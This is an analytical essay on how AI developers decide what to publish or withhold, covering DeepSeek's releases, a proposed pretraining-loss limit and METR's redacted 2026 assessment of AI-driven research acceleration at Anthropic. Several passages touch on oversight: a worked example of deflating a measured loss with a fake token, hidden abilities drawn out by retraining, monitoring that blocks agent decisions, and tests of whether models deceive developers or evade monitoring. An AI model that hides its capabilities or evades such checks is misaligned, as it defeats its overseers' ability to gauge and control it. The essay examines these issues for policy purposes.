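DeepSeek's stated reason was the opposite of Anthropic's. It announced that "every line shared becomes collective momentum that accelerates the journey". Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had given more practical reasons in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He thought that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing quickly, and that publishing attracts talented staff. A company can therefore have commercial reasons to publish as well as to keep secrets. On the sixth day DeepSeek described how it serves its models and calculated a theoretical profit margin of 545%, which gave engineers useful information and also promoted the company.

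DeepSeek did not release its training data or the complete software that runs its models. It explained in April 2025 that the software was tied to its internal systems and that its small team couldn't maintain a public version, so it would contribute individual features to open projects instead. Developers thus hold back some material because preparing it for outside use takes work, not because of concerns about misuse, acceleration or competition.

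Other developers quickly put the release to use. By early May 2025, about ten weeks later, the team behind SGLang, an open framework for serving models, had used DeepSeek's libraries to build a system that nearly matched the speed DeepSeek had reported for its own.

### How long a withheld method stays secret

The clearest evidence comes from cases in which somebody later published an equivalent.

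| What the developer withheld | Announced | Public equivalent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the full GPT-2 | February 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's copy, August 2019 | 6 months |
| Weights of GPT-3 | May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 2 years |
| Training method of o1 | September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Code of AlphaEvolve | May 2025 | OpenEvolve, May 2025 | Less than a month |

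Cost explains much of the difference. OpenAI had described how it built GPT-2 and GPT-3. But training a model the size of GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, and few organizations had a reason to pay for a copy they would give away. Even Meta gave the largest OPT model only to researchers who applied for it. By contrast, a programmer could rebuild AlphaEvolve's scaffold on an ordinary budget.

OpenAI revealed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, but did not explain how. It also hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly for "competitive advantage". Four months later, DeepSeek published R1 with its weights and a description of the training, and OpenAI's Mark Chen said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, so rediscovery alone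 may not explain the four-month gap.

These cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because such a table leaves out methods that nobody has rediscovered. The range still matters, because the effect of publishing a method depends on how long others would have taken to get it anyway. By the rough formula Kwa used, publishing code that makes every experiment 1.25 times as fast would bring later developments forward by about two weeks if others were four months from having it, and by about two and a half months if they were two years away.

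Methods also spread without papers, so a company that stops publishing them blocks only one route. ChinaTalk describes Chinese developers as "drafting" behind American ones, like cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Followers can train on a rival's outputs, adopt efficiency gains that others have already proved, or buy the same training tasks and specialized datasets for less. They can also pick up ideas from blog posts or at parties, or steal them. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that following closely gains Chinese developers about seven months.

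### Figures on AI's share of AI research

By late 2026 the leading companies were publishing much more about how far AI had taken over their own research. OpenAI's first such account, *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared on September 6 and announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI argued that the public can't take part in decisions about AI without knowing how AI is driving research inside the companies.

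A follow-up on November 18, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), covered how much OpenAI's staff use agents, how researchers spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such measures.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August and took some part in more than 90% of it. The company also reported that its monitoring systems blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' decisions. In one week in July, 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work.

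These figures show how much AI does but don't explain how to make it do more, so under Bostrom's distinction they are openness about capabilities rather than about technical methods. They also suit the companies commercially, because a high share of automated research appeals to investors as well as warning regulators. Anthropic published its numbers about two months before its shares began trading.

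### AI-found science released through outside experts

On September 21, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing math problems. It set up a group of mathematicians to advise it on how to share the results with other mathematicians. OpenAI didn't say which problems the model had solved, and mathematicians complained that they couldn't check the results.

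In October OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts written by an AI model under an open license. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The release included estimates of the computing used and summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts or the model's name. Readers can check the proofs, but without the prompts they can't tell how much help the model had.

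For three further results, announced on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to understand the work. It called the manuscripts raw research data. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?* describes what the experts recommended:

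- For the proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry and analysis, OpenAI should publish the model's output so that any mathematician could study it.
- For the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held assumption about how hard certain computing problems are, it should publish the output while a group that includes two of the hypothesis's originators writes an explanation.
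- For a result on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, a group of five physicists and mathematicians would decide whether to publish the output at all.

The experts work unpaid and sign no confidentiality agreements. OpenAI claims no academic credit for its models' discoveries, and it gave $5 million to the Simons Foundation for workshops and conferences on the results.

Many mathematicians were unhappy with the physics result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the group is holding a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, is mathematically sound. Its members want to be convinced that the proof is correct before they release it. But while it stays private, only a few people can check it for errors. Private replication of kernels has the same weakness.

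In *Getting Access*, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, made the harsher complaint that the group was keeping the proofs for its own use. Woit had also heard, partly secondhand, that a small circle of theorists was arranging preferred access to the companies' models. Some participants at a recent workshop had asked for sessions without people connected to AI companies because they feared the companies would take their ideas and develop them with better models.

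OpenAI said it released the proofs gradually to help academic fields understand and adapt to the results. None of the usual reasons for secrecy explains that choice, though competition could easily explain why it didn't release the model. The procedure shows that a company can let outsiders choose what to release. This would be harder with a training method, because the best-qualified outsiders often work for competitors.

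### Publishing a measure meant to slow AI down

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reported how well the company's models had learned from their first stage of training, information that companies had rarely shared (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki conceded that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on how well models learn in this first stage, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

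The measure is called pretraining loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave a probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and:

pretraining loss = average of −ln p over a set of texts the model has not seen

A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.91 means the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it contains the same information.

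Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to using loss as the main one, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally:

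| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Loss is also easy to manipulate, and a company facing this limit would have a reason to make its model look worse. Suppose the limit is 0.80 and a new model has a loss of 0.76. The company could make the model always give 5% of its probability to a made-up token that never occurs. This multiplies the probability of every real token by 0.95, which adds −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to the loss. The loss is now 0.81, which complies with the limit. The company ignores the made-up token when it uses the model, so the model is as capable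 as before.

An auditor would spot that trick easily. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an even cruder example, a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite the first time a Z appears. They worry more about subtle cases where it may be unclear whether anybody has cheated, such as when a company changes how it divides text into tokens or trains for something other than predicting the next token. They propose letting auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain a model to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden.

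Even an honest company might respond to a limit on pretraining in a way that defeats its purpose. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's concern that limiting only pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic had evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Competitors can also treat the published figures as targets to beat. According to Pachocki's account, as summarized in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. A competitor can now estimate how far it is from those levels and tell investors what abilities its models might gain by reaching them. Microsoft soon tested its newest base model on OpenAI's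 texts and announced a loss of 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft presented this as support for transparency, but the announcement also ranked its model against OpenAI's.

The curve also reveals some of OpenAI's strategy. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Kaplan similarly revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Rivals can infer that they could build a very strong model without exceeding that amount. The figure is also useful to lawmakers, because California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model.

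A limit on loss could also increase the number of secret methods. Larsen and colleagues expect that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. Somebody could steal or leak these methods, or a company could leave the agreement and catch up very quickly. They still support the proposal, preferably with limits on algorithmic research as well. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

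### Whether outsiders can tell safety from business

A company's stated reasons for withholding information are weak evidence of its motive, because it can truthfully give two at once. Anthropic gave two reasons for redacting METR's 2026 report on the company. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, describing the redacted details as both commercially sensitive and a possible "roadmap" for others.

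The company's own use of the result is more informative. If it keeps a training method secret but uses it at full speed, it slows its rivals but not the most advanced research, as a purely commercial company would. A company worried about acceleration also has reason to slow its own work. Anthropic said in November that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

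Outsiders can't easily confirm such promises. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. In October, Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors as a business risk, before presenting it to the public as a safety measure. That disclosure makes the delay more believable, because a company can be sued for false statements in a prospectus, but it doesn't show that the delay was long enough to matter.

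Another possible test is whether secrecy or delay costs the company money. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, including by holding back Mythos from February to June 2026. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. The size of these sacrifices is also hard to measure, because Amodei says many people joined Anthropic for its reputation for responsible practices, so the company recovers part of what it gives up by attracting better recruits.

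An end date for a delay is useful, but it doesn't show why the developer is delaying. OpenAI set a date for reconsidering GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse, while Google DeepMind's six-month embargo reportedly protects its competitive position. The event that ends a delay is better evidence of the motive. Under Google's 2023 rule, the delay ended when a product was ready, a condition unrelated to safety. A delay for safety should end when a defense is in place, an outside review is complete or somebody else has published the same thing.

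A company can share withheld material in confidence with governments or safety researchers whether it fears accelerating AI research or helping competitors, provided the recipients keep the material secret and don't compete with the company. Its willingness to share therefore doesn't show which fear is the motive. A refusal, though, may mean that the company is hiding bad news, such as a finding that its model is less safe than a rival's.

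OpenAI has begun to give this kind of access under written rules. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, it named four outside organizations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can conclude. It can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

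These terms set a criterion for redaction and rule out the worst one. But "confidential" covers both a training trick that would help every developer and a customer list that would interest only a competitor. Readers could judge the company's motives much better if it labeled each redaction by its reason (misuse, acceleration or competition) and let the assessor dispute the label.

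## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic and its redactions

A company can let an outside reviewer see evidence it won't publish, and the reviewer can then publish conclusions. The most detailed such review so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers could see only part of the reasoning behind that conclusion.

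### What METR saw

METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the material Anthropic provided, which included:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts agents had spent on them
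- records of improvements in training methods and in how efficiently the company used its chips and data
- the compute that went into different kinds of training
- headcount, and which staff members were responsible for which advances
- code output, staff surveys and spending on AI agents over time
- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own

METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of topics, though the most sensitive topics were off limits. It then sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages.

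METR called this access unprecedented, but much of it came through a few people. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, whom it considered the company's best-informed experts on measuring acceleration. They collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. According to The Indian Express, METR admitted that its "pipeline of information was relatively narrow" and that Anthropic denied a small number of its requests. Relying on two experts can save a reviewer months, but the reviewer may miss evidence that the experts don't think to mention.

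KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies let it use their models for free. Anthropic therefore could not withhold a fee if it disliked the result, but it could decide not to invite METR back.

### How benchmark scores become a rate

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI developed to combine many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is a poor measure of speed because no model can score above 100%, so progress seems to slow as models approach the top. The Epoch index avoids this by treating benchmarks like exam questions of different difficulty. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a number a for how sharply it separates strong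 models from weak ones:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A statistical program finds the values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points more capable should score 73%, and one 20 points more capable should score 88%. A rise from 73% to 88% therefore represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%.

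To turn the index into a rate, an analyst plots the best score so far against time and fits one straight line before a chosen date and another after it. The acceleration is the ratio of their slopes:

acceleration = points gained per year after the date ÷ points gained per year before it

Only models that set a new record affect this calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't set one, for example, because Mythos Preview had come out earlier and scored higher.

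The estimated speedup can depend heavily on the date chosen for the break in the trend. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it tried two dates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, but the line fitted after that break covered only two months. METR put the break at October 2025 and had about a year of later models, so its estimate depends less on any one of them. It found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since then as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

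The size of the acceleration also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index, which covers all developers, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. For its overall conclusion, METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which mostly avoids counting that speedup again. But METR warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 20 points a year instead of 15.5, for example, a rise to 28.8 would be an acceleration of only 1.44 times.

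The confidence interval doesn't cover doubts about the index itself. The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it could overstate progress on open-ended work. METR also noted that it had sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world effects. After considering other evidence, METR judged the overall pace to be about twice the old rate, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

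### Why unreleased models raised the estimate

Anthropic had been raising its own estimate of the speedup. Mowshowitz recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, put it at 1.5 times or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 then put it at 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that the last of them finished training in September or October.

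The internal models' scores make it much harder to argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could make that argument.

Public models give a misleading trend when the delay before release changes. If a company always waited two months, the public trend would run two months late but have the same slope. But if the company gained 30 points in a year while its delay grew from two months to six, the public would see those points arrive over 16 months, a rate of only 22.5 points a year. To correct for this, outsiders would need to know when the company finished each model and how well it scored, which only someone with internal access can tell them.

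### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's compute was already growing before October 2025, so continued growth at the same rate can't explain a steeper trend. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very uncertain about this number and thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant. KSL reports that they also saw "signs of life" from AI systems that might soon make important contributions on their own.

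The 80% figure means AI had probably not doubled Anthropic's pace by itself. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so Anthropic's pace without it would have been 1.2. AI research acceleration, the actual pace divided by the pace without AI, is then 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67. The same calculation gives 1.23 if the new pace is 1.3 and 2.14 if it is 3. All three results would be somewhat higher if AI was already helping before October 2025, as it probably was.

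This matters because Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling attributable to AI when it judges whether a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the part of the threshold about dramatic acceleration.

The staff polls suggested a far larger effect, but METR discounted them as casual answers about individual work. The October average was 12x, twice the figure employees had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR said the surveys and interviews were consistent with a doubling of the pace. However, answers like these would also fit a much smaller or larger effect.

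METR had not expected to find an acceleration this large. In uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the first part of the assessment, METR explains that research normally brings diminishing returns and that progress in AI depends on growing compute. To speed up without faster growth in compute, a company would probably need remarkable growth in something else. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team, but most of those who worked on the project accepted the doubling after seeing the internal evidence. Because they had been skeptical, their acceptance is some reason to believe the result, though readers can't see most of the evidence that persuaded them.

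### What Anthropic removed and why

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but not METR's broad conclusions about risk. METR could also tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended significantly on it. The public version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, but METR couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

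Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and this may be the most important redaction. The benchmark index shows what has already happened, and readers can follow roughly how METR calculated the rate. Any further speedup in research depends on whether the company runs short of ideas, chips or data. Readers know that METR tentatively found no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but they can't judge whether METR was too worried or not worried enough.

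McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about. In the full statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, called this a trade-off, and said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

Readers who see only that a passage is missing can't tell which of the two reasons applied to it, or how much its removal slows other developers. If the missing passages let a rival double its pace six months earlier than it otherwise would have, the rival would gain six months of progress, but if they made its research only 5% faster for those six months, it would gain about nine days. Most of the material on METR's list is measurements, which are less useful to a rival than instructions. But a record of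 which changes improved training the most could save a rival many failed experiments. Other leading developers also use AI heavily in their research and may already know some of what Anthropic removed.

The published conclusions could also help rivals a little. They show that a company can double its pace without faster growth in compute and while still using AI mainly as an assistant.

### What readers can still check

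Anthropic first decides which requests for data to grant. The evidence then goes to a small group at METR. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may see information about unreleased models, and they use codenames to discuss it. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it also means fewer METR staff can check their colleagues' work for mistakes.

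METR then writes the report, and Anthropic removes what it doesn't want to make public. METR says that the table or the surrounding text accounts for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, so Anthropic can't hide that an important conclusion depends on secret evidence, and readers can tell roughly where evidence is missing.

Some of the remaining claims are much easier to check than others. Readers can compare the scores of public and internal models over time, and check the public models' scores against Epoch AI's index. If Anthropic later releases Models 2 to 4, outsiders can test them to see whether their scores were plausible. In late 2027, they can also see whether a bottleneck has appeared. They have no comparable way to check the claim that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI.

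METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal for such important questions. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. Another competent reviewer with the same access might therefore have chosen a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. This makes the missing evidence more important than it would be if the data had allowed only one reading, which a trustworthy reviewer could simply have reported.

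Redactions are less of a problem when the reviewer can say that they don't matter. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work, and found that publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. That review checked Anthropic's argument, much of which readers could see, whereas in 2026 METR had to make the argument itself and much of its evidence was redacted.

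The terms of METR's joint review of four companies in early 2026 had a different weakness. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the report, but until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without the public being told. A company with alarming results could have left, and readers would have seen a reassuring report about the others. Even without such a clause, voluntary reviews cover only companies that agree to take part. The November assessment gives no comparable figure for OpenAI or Google, so readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic's acceleration is unusual.

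### Requests for the full report

Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and wanted fewer redactions, but accepted them if they were necessary to get a report at all. Mowshowitz also endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought lawmakers should read the full report and learn whatever else the company knows. The Indian Express reported that other critics called Anthropic's position contradictory because the company warns about dangerous AI while helping to bring it closer. Amodei had publicly called for a slower pace on September 12, a month into METR's investigation.

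A UK House of Commons committee asked for the full text on November 27. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, writing that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the missing information was too sensitive to share. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this didn't rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He added that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

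Byrne's argument is hard to answer with Anthropic's two stated reasons, because both concern what competitors would do with the information, and a parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models. The remaining worry is a leak. If each reader has a 99.5% chance of keeping the secret, as in the example Wasil and colleagues used, adding 20 readers creates about a 10% chance of a leak. Anthropic could lower that risk by letting a few people read the report in a secure room without taking copies.

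The committee would also need expert help, since even METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence. The British government's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models. White mentioned this partnership in the letter but did not offer the institute the report. A second group of experts could say whether it agreed with METR's estimates, so readers would no longer depend on one organization's judgment. Congress could require something similar by subpoena, which would be harder for Anthropic to refuse than Byrne's request because the company is based in San Francisco and American courts can enforce the subpoena.

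### What the redacted report still achieved

The best defense of the arrangement is that the public learned something important without having to take Anthropic's word for it. Benzinga (2026) described Anthropic's own assessment in August, in which the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. It also said it had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements.

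METR reviewed that assessment separately and, according to its list of publications, published the review on the same day as its own report. METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report, and KSL quotes its finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had made a related criticism, objecting that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

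This criticism is better evidence of METR's independence than the headline figure. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and investors might well be attracted to a company whose products were improving twice as fast. A finding that the company's risk report had understated the acceleration has much less commercial appeal, and METR was still able to publish it.

On November 5 McCandlish wrote that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, its position under its safety policy, and some new precautions. Some of this came out separately within days, including the estimate of 1.88x that accompanied Mythos 5.2 and the statement to investors about the threshold. White wrote to the committee a month later and mentioned Amodei's essays and the voluntary steps described in them, but not a report of this kind.

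An analysis by Anthropic would help readers see where the company and METR disagree. But readers still couldn't check METR's judgment unless the analysis included some of the missing evidence. Anthropic could release that evidence gradually, because much of it will become less useful to rivals as they catch up. Details of a model that finished training in July 2026 may be of little use to them by late 2027. If Anthropic published those details then, readers could check part of METR's judgment, though too late to affect decisions already based on it.
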